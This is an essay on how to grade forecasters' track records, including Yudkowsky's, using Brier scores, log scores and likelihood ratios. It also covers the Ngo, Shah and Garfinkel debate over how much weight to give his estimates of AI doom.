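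Many of the misses came from timing. In 2018 the State of AI Report predicted that access to chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. The graders marked this a miss in 2019, although by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. In 2023 the report predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model, which also counted as a miss because it happened after the deadline. The graders defend the one-year deadline by arguing that a forecast without one can't really be wrong. Most of Yudkowsky's claims have no deadline, so if he had predicted the same events, he could have waited for them to happen and then taken credit.

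These grades cannot measure calibration, because the predictions have no probabilities attached. The graders also warn against comparing the share of correct predictions with a coin toss, because most of the predictions are about events that are unlikely in any given year. Someone could get a much higher share right by predicting every year that nothing unusual would happen.

Planned Obsolescence (2026), a blog about the future of AI, tried a method halfway between words and numbers. In January 2026 it chose an easier and a harder task in each of five areas, and gave AI about an 80% chance of managing the easier one by the end of the year and about a 20% chance for the harder one. The author graded all ten predictions on 13 August, with a lot of help from two language models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol.

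| Area | Easier task (80%) | By August | Harder task (20%) | By August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play *Pokémon* as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player with 50 hours of practice at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's party for about 20 guests | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute story from one paragraph | Not yet | Make a short film of festival standard | Not done |
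| Making games | Make a simple two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make a game as good as some named favourites | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Unclear |

Three of the ten results are open to argument, and the average score depends heavily on how they are judged. Suppose the year had ended on the day of the grading. An 80% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.04 if AI managed the task and 0.64 if it didn't, and a 20% forecast gets the reverse. If AI could organise the party and make the visual novel but could not write the paper, the average over all ten forecasts is 0.10, which is very good. If it could write the paper but not do the other two, the average is 0.28, which is worse than saying 50% every time.

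This can happen even to someone grading their own forecast, as the paper shows. The author at first thought that AI had clearly passed the test, because AI agents had answered more than a dozen open mathematical questions. Several people objected that the agents could not yet explain their results well enough to write a publishable paper. The author then decided that the result was ambiguous, but that AI had met the test in spirit, because the January forecast had mostly been about the mathematics.

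### Language models and outside graders

The two models disagreed about whether an AI had organised a party. Fable's verdict was that this had probably happened somewhere without anyone publishing the fact, while Sol's was that it probably had not happened. The author leaned toward Sol's verdict but left the result as unclear. Fable also graded the four-minute video as done at first, but when the author asked both models for specific examples, they found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming around.

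That request for examples is probably the most useful part for anyone who wants to grade Yudkowsky. A language model could read all of his essays and mailing-list messages, which few volunteers would do, and a grader could require it to quote the exact passage behind each verdict. Like people, the model would usually know how events turned out before it read the prediction, which could bias its verdicts. Two models trained on much the same text may also make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent people.

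Outside human graders have no reason to flatter the forecaster, but they still have to decide how much each forecast matters. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues describe a 2012 exercise in which CXO Advisory Group, a firm in Virginia, ranked 68 market forecasters on 6,582 forecasts. The firm did not publish full details of its grading method. It weighted every forecast equally and did not adjust for how many predictions each forecaster had made, though some had made only a handful and others a great many.

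Comparing hit rates can rank the wrong person first when one person has made far more forecasts than the other. Someone who gets 5 forecasts right out of 6 has a hit rate of 83%, but a person tossing a coin would do at least that well about 11% of the time. Someone who gets 60 right out of 100 has a hit rate of 60%, but that record is better evidence of skill because a coin-tosser would do at least that well only about 3% of the time.

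Equal weights would be a worse problem for Yudkowsky, because his dismissal of Cyc would count as much as his prediction that one project will overtake the world. A reader deciding whether to believe him about extinction cares much more about the second. Any other weights are open to dispute too, and graders who choose them after reading the results can favour either side.

### Choosing what to count

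Garfinkel said that he had picked Yudkowsky's failures, but a sample can also be biased unintentionally. Planned Obsolescence notes that its author chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and that such tasks tend to be easier for AI systems. The author therefore hesitated to conclude from the early successes that more extreme milestones would also come sooner. Gradings of Yudkowsky have a similar bias, because his claims about Cyc and computing power are fairly easy to check, but nobody can yet check the claims about superintelligence that matter most to his argument.

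People also tend to remember a striking success without asking how many attempts there were. A commenter under the post by Jotto999 reported that Yudkowsky had once tried to time the stock market, and had bought on 23 March 2020, the very day it reached its low for the year. There are about 250 trading days in a year, so a random purchase has a 0.4% chance of hitting the lowest. But if a hundred readers of the forum had each bought on a random day, the chance that at least one of them hit it would have been

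1 − (249/250)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 33%

and that reader's purchase is the one people would have talked about. The commenter knew of only this one attempt by Yudkowsky, which is not quite the same as knowing that he made only one.

A count of failures can mislead in the same way. Another commenter found a public register of bets that listed two for Yudkowsky, both lost. A third pointed out that one was at even money, but in the other Yudkowsky had staked 1 against Gwern's 20. A bet at those odds is worth taking for anyone who thinks the chance of winning is above 1/21, or about 5%. If Yudkowsky thought he had a 10% chance of winning, he also thought he had a 90% chance of losing, so the loss is almost no evidence against him.

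Graders also have to decide what a claim meant, when they already know which reading would make it true. Their choice determines whether Yudkowsky gets a success or a failure for his argument that the distance between a dull person and Einstein is far smaller than the distance between a chimpanzee and the dull person. Christiano took this to imply that AI would pass quickly from mediocre to excellent human performance, and in 2022 he thought the prediction was doing badly in one field after another. Another commenter took it as a claim about brains, and thought it still looked true because he doubted that Einstein's brain had more than twice the computing power of an ordinary one. Christiano didn't dispute this, and guessed that the difference was about 10%.

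Yudkowsky later claimed his tweet about Metaculus as an advance prediction. Eli Tyre, another LessWrong user, observed that if Metaculus's date had stayed where it was, Yudkowsky could have said he was only asking a question, and more likely everyone would have forgotten the tweet. A statement that could only ever be counted as a success is no evidence of foresight, even if its author was sincere.

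Finally, a correct prediction deserves little credit if nearly everyone would have made it, as artifex said of the same tweet. For scored forecasts, Jotto999 suggested comparing a person's log score with the community's score at the time of the forecast. For claims in words, Shah proposed a looser test in a comment on *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. He said that evaluating someone's beliefs meant seeing how reasonable they look overall, given what other people thought when the person stated them.

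How good Yudkowsky's record looks depends on whom he is compared with. Kokotajlo defended Yudkowsky's claim to have judged the importance of AGI better than other early effective altruists. He recalled that about ten years earlier, most people in those circles had thought AGI was fifty to a hundred years away, if it would ever matter. Yudkowsky looks very good compared with them, but less unusual compared with Legg, who co-founded a company to build AGI and expected deep learning to succeed.

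### Comparing two views by their surprises

A person who wants to compare Yudkowsky with Hanson can ask whose view made events less surprising, as 1a3orn did. The method is the same division of probabilities as for the two Olympiad forecasts, except that the grader has to estimate the probabilities. The result is called the likelihood ratio, and

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The probabilities in this table are invented, but the observations are real. The second observation concerns Hanson's prediction, which Davis quoted, that AI able to use Cyc's database would be feasible "well before" AI able to use ordinary human writing.

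| Observation | Probability on Hanson's view | Probability on Yudkowsky's view | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huge companies with enormous computing power lead the field | 50% | 10% | 5 to 1 for Hanson |
| AI learned to use ordinary writing without anything like Cyc | 10% | 40% | 4 to 1 for Yudkowsky |

A reader who starts out thinking the two views are equally likely would give Hanson's view a probability of 5/6, or 83%, after considering only the companies, and Yudkowsky's view 4/5, or 80%, after considering only the writing. Considering both gives odds of 5 to 4 for Hanson, or 56%, which is close to where the reader began. Two people who agree on every number in the table could therefore favor opposite views if each considered only one of the observations.

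They could also count one observation twice. Someone who favours Hanson might list the size of the companies and the shortage of chips as separate items, each worth 5 to 1. The odds then become 5 × 5 / 4, which raises Hanson's probability to 86%. But once a reader knows that huge companies are training enormous models, a shortage of chips is hardly a surprise on either view. If the shortage is worth only 1.1 to 1, Hanson's probability is 58%.

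The ratios are rough. If each could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the final probability for Hanson could be from 24% to 83%. Neither man wrote down such probabilities in 2008, so the grader supplies them now, knowing what happened. Davis warned that explaining why events were unsurprising on your view is not much harder than making up reasons for the view in the first place. The calculation is still useful because it makes people state which observation they disagree about and by how much, but its final number should be trusted much less than a score on registered forecasts.

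### Being right with too much confidence

All these methods need an event that settles the claim. Yudkowsky's argument for many-worlds has none, so Christiano did not regard it as a matter of track record. Commenters on *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* nevertheless disagreed about whether he could be right about many-worlds and still deserve blame for being too sure.

The former physicist who shared Yudkowsky's opinion thought this made little sense. He asked readers to imagine that most mathematicians believe 5 + 5 = 10 and a minority believe it is 11. Because 10 is correct, he would give the most credit to people who say 10 and add that anyone who disagrees is simply wrong, then to people who say 10 more humbly, then to people who humbly say 11, and the least to people who are certain of 11. By this argument, critics have to say whether many-worlds is correct before complaining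 about Yudkowsky's tone. If the evidence can't settle the question, Yudkowsky was wrong to say it can, but the physicist would call that an error about physics rather than overconfidence.

His ranking agrees with the log score, but only when the grader knows the answer. With many-worlds, graders have to use their own credence. If a grader gives the theory a probability g, and someone else has stated a probability p, the score that the grader should expect for that person is

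g × ln(p) + (1 − g) × ln(1 − p)

The table compares two invented statements of confidence.

| Grader's own credence in many-worlds | Expected score for someone who says 99.99999% | Expected score for someone who says 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9999% | −0.00002 | −0.010 |
| 99.9% | −0.016 | −0.015 |
| 90% | −1.61 | −0.47 |

The bolder statement scores better only if the grader is more than about 99.91% sure of many-worlds. The physicist was that sure, so he was consistent in giving Yudkowsky extra credit. A grader who thinks the theory is 90% likely should mark Yudkowsky down for the bolder statement, even though they agree with him about the physics.

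Bensinger's coin example makes the same point for a claim that does resolve. He accepted that someone can be right and overconfident at once, but he did not accept that this was true of Yudkowsky. He took Yudkowsky to be saying only that the quantum state never physically collapses and that all of it is in some sense real. On this reading, Yudkowsky was not making the bigger and less certain claim that he could explain where the probabilities in quantum mechanics come from.

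The critic who had raised the example listed reasons for doubt that no amount of thought could remove. There is no experimental test, physicists may replace quantum mechanics, someone may find a better interpretation, and there may be unknown problems. He guessed that together these justified at least 0.1% doubt. He also suspected that Yudkowsky did not understand the opposing views well enough to be so sure. The physicist replied that he was certain no God answers prayers, though he had read almost no theology and could not have argued the other side convincingly.

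Christiano objected to Yudkowsky's comparison of many-worlds with the Earth's motion round the Sun. Astronomers can watch the planets, so the claim about the Earth would survive even if physicists were badly wrong about the basic laws. The other worlds are inferred only from the theory, and might have to be abandoned with it. Christiano also thought Yudkowsky had somewhat overstated how many physicists disagreed with him. As a doctoral student, Christiano had asked his adviser, Umesh Vazirani, why he was unsympathetic to many-worlds. Vazirani replied that he didn't know what the "worlds" were supposed to be, since there was only the quantum state. Christiano considered this a reasonable objection to the wording. He would have been fairly surprised if Yudkowsky's confidence let him predict any experiment better than physicists could.

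Nobody in the exchange knew what probability Yudkowsky would have given many-worlds, which he had called obvious. One participant argued that people use this word for claims they hold with very different degrees of certainty. Someone who has seen photographs of a tiger, and tiger prints near the bodies of several people in a town, might say that a tiger is obviously to blame and lose patience with neighbours who still suspect a bear, while still allowing some chance that the photographs are a hoax. The participant thought that 99% was a defensible credence in many-worlds and was compatible with what Yudkowsky wrote. The critic had used 99.99999% as an illustration. If a grader is 90% sure of the theory, 99% is mildly overconfident and 99.99999% is seriously overconfident, but the grader cannot tell from Yudkowsky's text which number to score.

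## What a mixed record implies for how much to defer

Ngo and Shah both thought Yudkowsky was systematically overconfident, but in a long exchange under Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* they disagreed about how readers should respond. Ngo, who had said that a mixed record comes with doing original work, wanted readers to correct for the overconfidence and then give Yudkowsky's outlook a lot of weight. Garfinkel wanted them to weigh his estimates like those of any other informed person. Shah mostly defended Garfinkel's assumption that such estimates matter to people who have to make a decision now.

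### Ideas or numbers

Ngo thought deference was mainly useful for choosing which ideas about AI to take seriously, since there are far more than anyone can examine. He had argued that halving an overconfident credence would change few alignment grants, and he thought exact credences matter even less as decisions become more complicated. A funder who estimates several quantities needs to know whether errors in them are likely to occur together, and can learn this only from the expert's reasons. For example, if Yudkowsky is wrong about how suddenly AI will take off, he may also be wrong about how little people can learn from weaker systems. A funder who copied both estimates without the reasoning might treat them as two independent grounds for pessimism.

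One commenter objected that a factor of two matters a great deal when every option is dangerous. Any strategy for avoiding a nuclear war might also cause one, and people working on alignment sometimes push in opposite directions on the same question. Ngo answered that if the expected benefit of pushing is less than twice the expected harm, altruists should usually work on something else.

That answer doesn't fully rescue his argument. Suppose some drastic measure would save humanity in 5% of the cases where AI would otherwise destroy it, and would destroy humanity in 5% of the cases where it would otherwise survive. If p is the probability of doom, the measure changes the chance of survival by

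0.05p − 0.05(1 − p)

At 90% credence, this has an expected gain of 4 percentage points, and the expected benefit is nine times the expected harm. Halving the credence to 45% turns the gain into a loss of half a percentage point and reverses the decision, so a reader who adopted the higher credence could do real damage.

Shah thought his estimates and Yudkowsky's usually differed by much more than a factor of two. In his example of pandemic work, they differed by a factor of more than 5,000. He also asked whether someone should set up an organisation to solve Yudkowsky's health problems. He guessed that Yudkowsky would expect to reduce the risk of extinction by 10 percentage points if he had more energy and better project management, and would expect the rest of the field to reduce it by no more than 0.01 points even with full funding. On those figures, Yudkowsky's health matters 1,000 times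 as much as all other alignment work. Shah would have said it matters between a tenth and a hundredth as much as that work, so their valuations differ by a factor of at least 10,000.

Ngo called these numbers wild and did not think Yudkowsky had ever claimed so much. Shah replied that he was trying to predict Yudkowsky's opinions accurately, and that people who insist Yudkowsky meant something more normal usually seem to be wrong.

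### Ngo's calculation and Shah's objection

Ngo instead assumed that the health organisation's value depended mainly on whether a few claims behind Yudkowsky's research were true. He supposed that Yudkowsky gave these claims a 90% chance, while Ngo and every other researcher gave them 10%. Someone who deferred entirely to Yudkowsky would then value the organisation at 0.9, nine times as much as someone who deferred to Ngo.

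But nobody was proposing to defer entirely. If a funder treats Yudkowsky as one ordinary researcher among many, the value stays at about 0.1. If the funder halves his credence to correct for overconfidence and gives the result 30% of the total weight, the value is

0.3 × 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.205

The two policies differ by a factor of about two, which Ngo considered small.

Shah said this seemed "like a crazy way to do cost-effectiveness analyses". He compared a charity that treats children for parasitic worms with GiveDirectly, which gives poor people cash. If one donor thinks the supporters of deworming are 70% likely to be right and another thinks 50%, their valuations differ by a factor of only 1.4 on Ngo's method. The method uses the probability that the supporters are right but leaves out how much better deworming would be than cash if they were. It also arbitrarily limits how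 far valuations can differ, since a critic who gives a project's supporters a 10% chance of being right can never value it at less than a tenth of what they do. Shah thought funders should compare one action with another, such as help for Yudkowsky's health with all other alignment work.

Comparing actions brings a different problem when people average across opinions. Take Shah's figures and give Yudkowsky's supposed opinion 15% of the weight. If other alignment work is worth 1 on both views, the health project is worth

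0.15 × 1,000 + 0.85 × 0.1 ≈ 150

But if the health project is worth 1 on both views, the other work is worth

0.15 × 0.001 + 0.85 × 10 ≈ 8.5

The health project now looks less than an eighth as valuable as the other work, even though the opinions and weights are the same, because the answer depends on which project the funder holds fixed. Both men could avoid this by stating every value in percentage points of extinction risk, but Shah had only guessed at Yudkowsky's figures and gave none of his own.

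### A panel of advisers

In *Deferring* (Cotton-Barratt, 2022), a forum post from the month before the dispute, the author points out that people can defer on questions of fact or on questions of what to do. Ngo and Shah had been arguing mostly about facts. Ngo now explained that he wanted people to work out what each adviser's whole outlook recommends and then find a compromise between the recommendations. Shah restated this as a procedure:

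1. Choose a panel of people to defer to.
2. Give each person a weight according to how good they seem.
3. Divide resources among the policies they recommend, in proportion to the weights.

Ngo had in mind worldview diversification, in which a funder that finds several conflicting worldviews plausible, as Open Philanthropy does, sets aside some money for each. An adviser with 15% of the weight would direct £1.5 million of a £10 million budget whether they put the chance of doom at 90% or 99.99%, so no adviser could take the whole budget by making a more extreme claim.

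Shah agreed that this was a reasonable model and that most of his earlier calculations made little sense under it. But he thought the same problem remained in choosing the weights, which determine how much influence each adviser has. Cutting one from 0.5 to 0.3 shifts a fifth of all the resources. On this model, Garfinkel would be saying that people give Yudkowsky too much weight.

Ngo expected changes in the weights to have less effect than this, because advisers care about different decisions. He imagined a parliament whose delegates represent different worldviews. If they vote on every question separately, their decisions may not fit together, so he wanted them to negotiate one overall plan. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, similarly separates voting from bargaining in the guide to its tool for combining moral worldviews.

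Delegates can gain more influence over one decision by concentrating their votes on it. Suppose the delegates for Yudkowsky's worldview have 20 votes and the rest have 80. They vote on how to spend a biosecurity budget and what to teach the most promising new alignment researchers, and each side's share of a decision equals its share of the votes cast on it. If everyone splits their votes evenly between the two, Yudkowsky's delegates get 20% of each decision. If they put all 20 votes into teaching, while the others put 60 into biosecurity and 20 into teaching, they get half the teaching time and no biosecurity money. Ngo expected a compromise roughly like this.

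Shah was not persuaded, because delegates for every worldview want money and people's time, and bargaining does not create more of either. Raising Yudkowsky's weight from 10% to 20% still doubles what his delegates can spend. Ngo answered that more money would change little in alignment, because in 2022 people did not know how to use it. Shah replied that the change in weight would also affect other resources. Someone who had been steering a tenth of newcomers toward Yudkowsky's approach would now steer a fifth. People with political influence might also use more of it to help one secretive laboratory take the lead, which Shah guessed Yudkowsky would prefer, and less of it to promote particular safety methods.

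Ngo found it ironic that deciding how much to defer to Yudkowsky required a theory of ideal cooperation, since Yudkowsky was probably the person he trusted most on that subject.

### How to set the weights

Ngo soon revised the second step. He thought a person's weight should depend on how well their past advice would have worked for someone in the reader's position, because good forecasters can be bad advisers. He imagined a version of Kurzweil who correctly foresaw the importance of computing power but believed that individuals cannot affect the future, and who therefore might have no idea which actions make a difference. Shah answered that this Kurzweil would also have no preference between actions, so his votes would do no harm. Ngo replied that even a tiny preference would lead Kurzweil to put all his votes behind one option.

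Shah and Ngo both accepted that readers can rarely judge an adviser's future usefulness directly and need proxies that are easier to judge. Shah rated three such proxies on a ten-point scale, and Ngo disputed some of them.

| Proxy | How easy to judge (Shah) | How closely it tracks future impact (Shah) | How closely it tracks future impact (Ngo) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of beliefs | 5 | 3 | 1 or 2 for calibration, 3 for being right about the direction |
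| Coherence | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Results of past advice | 1 | 7 | No mark |

Ngo gave calibration little weight because leading experts are often badly calibrated even when they understand their field well. People who achieve a lot also have reasons to sound confident, such as persuading others to work with them. Shah agreed that being right about the direction of events is more informative than being well calibrated.

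They disagreed most about coherence. Ngo thought that the biggest achievements often require a strong and coherent outlook, and that the errors in such an outlook are easier to see from history. Shah would have given coherence a 7 for the general public, but he thought nearly everyone readers would consider deferring to is already coherent, so it does little to distinguish between them. He also thought several coherent outlooks can conflict without history clearly refuting any. Ngo replied that experts often lose their coherence on unconventional subjects, as machine-learning researchers do on AGI. As another example, he recalled an interview in which the economist Tyler Cowen named banning alcohol as the most valuable cause, apparently from personal intuition.

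Ngo thought the results of Yudkowsky's past advice were fairly easy to judge, because Yudkowsky had got people to work on alignment much earlier. Shah doubted that anyone could measure those results well, since charities struggle to estimate even their own impact. A single career also produces very few results, which makes it hard to tell good judgement from luck. Shah combined all the proxies intuitively, which he thought safer than trusting any one.

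### Inside views and Yudkowsky's own number

Most readers use accuracy as a proxy for how much to defer, which can mislead them if one person reports an inside view and another an all-things-considered view. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, shows how much the two can differ. The author had earlier estimated the probabilities of eleven claims about AI and combined them into an inside-view estimate of about 37.5%. The author thought this was far too high, adjusted it for various biases and for factors outside the model, and arrived at 3.38%.

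If Yudkowsky's inside view is 95%, it is 28 times the author's adjusted figure of 3.38% but only about 2.5 times the author's inside view. Much of the gap between 95% and 3.38% exists because only the author adjusted their estimate, so a reader who compared those figures might greatly overestimate how much the two models of AI differ. The adjustment doesn't always make such a difference. Ngo gave Yudkowsky's worldview a 15% or 20% chance of being right and thought his own all-things-considered figure was similar, because deferring to Yudkowsky cancelled out deferring to people who thought Yudkowsky was totally wrong.

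Averaging estimates that people have already adjusted toward each other's can also count one person twice. Suppose Yudkowsky's inside view is 90% and nine other people's are 10%, so the average is 18%. If each of the nine moves halfway toward that average, they all report 14%, and the average of the ten reported estimates rises to 21.6%. Yudkowsky's view then has an effective weight of about 14.5% instead of 10%. People can reduce this problem by saying whose opinions they relied on. *Epistemic humility*, an index page on the forum, lists an October 2022 post in which Sam Clarke asks people to do this when they report AI timelines.

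Nobody in the exchange knew Yudkowsky's own number, and Shah's 99.99% was hearsay. The participant who guessed about 95% thought Yudkowsky's estimate might fall further if he allowed for other people being right more often than him, but wasn't sure he would ever do so. Someone else gave his estimate as 96–98%, based on an anonymous survey from the year before, having guessed from the style of one response that Yudkowsky wrote it. Only five respondents had identified themselves as MIRI researchers, and a participant who knew the survey had no idea who had written that response.

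The uncertainty matters a great deal to anyone who would adopt his probability of doom from AI outright. The table shows how much of the value of work against extinction from pandemics remains at different levels of that probability.

| Probability of doom from AI | Share of the value that remains | Compared with a 50% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | 0.01% | 5,000 times lower |
| 98% | 2% | 25 times lower |
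| 95% | 5% | 10 times lower |
| 45% (90% after Ngo's correction) | 55% | Slightly higher |

Shah said that even if Yudkowsky's probability of AI catastrophe were 95%, their estimates of the value of different actions would still differ by orders of magnitude, though by fewer of them. Replacing a rumoured 99.99% with a guessed 95% makes pandemic work 500 times as valuable, because the chance of avoiding an AI catastrophe rises from 0.01% to 5%. A funder who wanted to copy Yudkowsky would need to ask him what his probability is and whether it already accounts for the chance that he is wrong.

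### Ngo's later theory

Ngo published his full theory in *Making decisions using multiple worldviews* on 13 July 2022, less than four weeks after Garfinkel's post (Ngo, 2022). He uses "worldview" broadly, to include ideologies, scientific theories and one person's outlook. He contrasts two ways of using several worldviews that a person can't merge into one. In the epistemic approach, the person judges how accurate each worldview has been, combines their probabilities, and then decides what to do. In the policy approach, which Ngo prefers, the person works out what each worldview recommends and combines those recommendations.

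Combining probabilities too early can produce a conclusion that no adviser accepts. Ngo gives the example of someone deciding whether to apply to the university MIT. One adviser thinks they will probably get in but regret going, and another thinks they will probably be rejected but would have loved it. Say the first gives a 90% chance of admission and a 10% chance of happiness there, and the second gives the reverse. Each adviser then thinks the chance of getting in and being happy is

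0.9 × 0.1 = 9%

Someone who averages the two answers to each question gets 50% for both, and an overall chance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%. Both advisers would advise against putting much effort into applying, but the 25% figure makes applying look much more worthwhile. Ngo accepts that a careful person would combine only the final estimates and avoid this mistake, but thinks most people don't.

He was also answering Gregory Lewis, who argued in his 2017 post "In defence of epistemic modesty" for giving other people's opinions their due weight on virtually every question. On Lewis's view, if 99 other people seem as trustworthy as you, your own opinion should get 1% of the weight. Under the policy approach, people can give their own worldview much more weight, because it is the one they understand well enough to apply in detail.

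Under this theory, a reader should give Yudkowsky more credit for predictions that were unusual and right in direction, and should penalise overconfidence mainly when it changed his advice. This helps him on the importance of AI, because he would have recommended much the same research even if he had thought doom less likely. It counts against him on nanotechnology, where his forecast was poor and also led him to give bad advice, urging people to hurry toward superintelligence.

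Ngo admits that advice is harder to check than predictions. A worldview may have implications for a dozen careers, but a person who enters one learns little about the other eleven. He also admits that delegates need to understand each other to bargain well, and lack of understanding was the original problem. He hopes that people's ordinary sense of a fair compromise will be good enough.

In the comments on *Making decisions using multiple worldviews*, one reader said the policy approach was "totally the wrong direction" because it treats each worldview as a black box. The reader thought most worldviews make strong claims about only a few things. Yudkowsky, for example, may have no firm prediction about several features of future AI, yet insist that they can't all turn out in the way that makes alignment easy. The reader considered that single claim more useful than his forecasts or his advice.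 Ngo answered that Christiano and others say the opposite, so anyone who collects such claims will soon have some that contradict each other. The reader was content to accept the contradiction and keep asking where each claim stops applying. The reader eventually suspected that they and Ngo mostly agreed, since Ngo had meant his method for people who lack the time or knowledge to examine the worldviews themselves.

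### Advice for newcomers, funders and researchers

| | Newcomer | Funder | Researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garfinkel: one informed voice among many | Start from the average estimate and don't be alarmed by one person's certainty | Use that average to divide money between AI and other dangers | Judge the arguments, since track records matter less |
| Shah: a panel with carefully chosen weights | Judge advisers partly by how reasonable their past beliefs were | Take care over the weights, because they move money and people | Spend little time on the weights |
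| Ngo: a real share for a corrected worldview | Take Yudkowsky's ideas seriously and discount his confidence | Fund some of what his worldview favours, unless others think it harmful | Develop a worldview of one's own |

Ngo's advice could lead funders to support unusual projects. Shah suggested two that Yudkowsky might favour: paying influential people millions of dollars to spend a week studying the arguments, and trying to achieve brain emulation before AGI. Ngo said he would support costly attempts of this kind as long as they did little harm according to other worldviews.

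The weights people suggested were fairly close. Garfinkel's comparison with "the next dozen people" suggests a weight of one thirteenth for Yudkowsky. A commenter who recommended thinking for oneself said that anyone determined to split their deference among ten people should include him, which suggests a tenth. Ngo gave Yudkowsky's worldview up to a fifth, but in his calculation he used 30% and halved Yudkowsky's credence. If Yudkowsky's estimate of doom is 95% and everyone else's is 5%, these weights give a newcomer averages of about 12%, 14%, 23% and, with the halved credence, 18%.

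A funder who accepted any of those averages would keep between 77% and 88% of the value of pandemic work, compared with 5% for a funder who adopted Yudkowsky's estimate. So the exact weight given to his view matters little for dividing money between AI and other dangers, as long as it is well short of complete deference. It matters more within alignment, where a panel that gave him 30% of the weight would send nearly four times as many people to the projects he favours as one that gave him a thirteenth.
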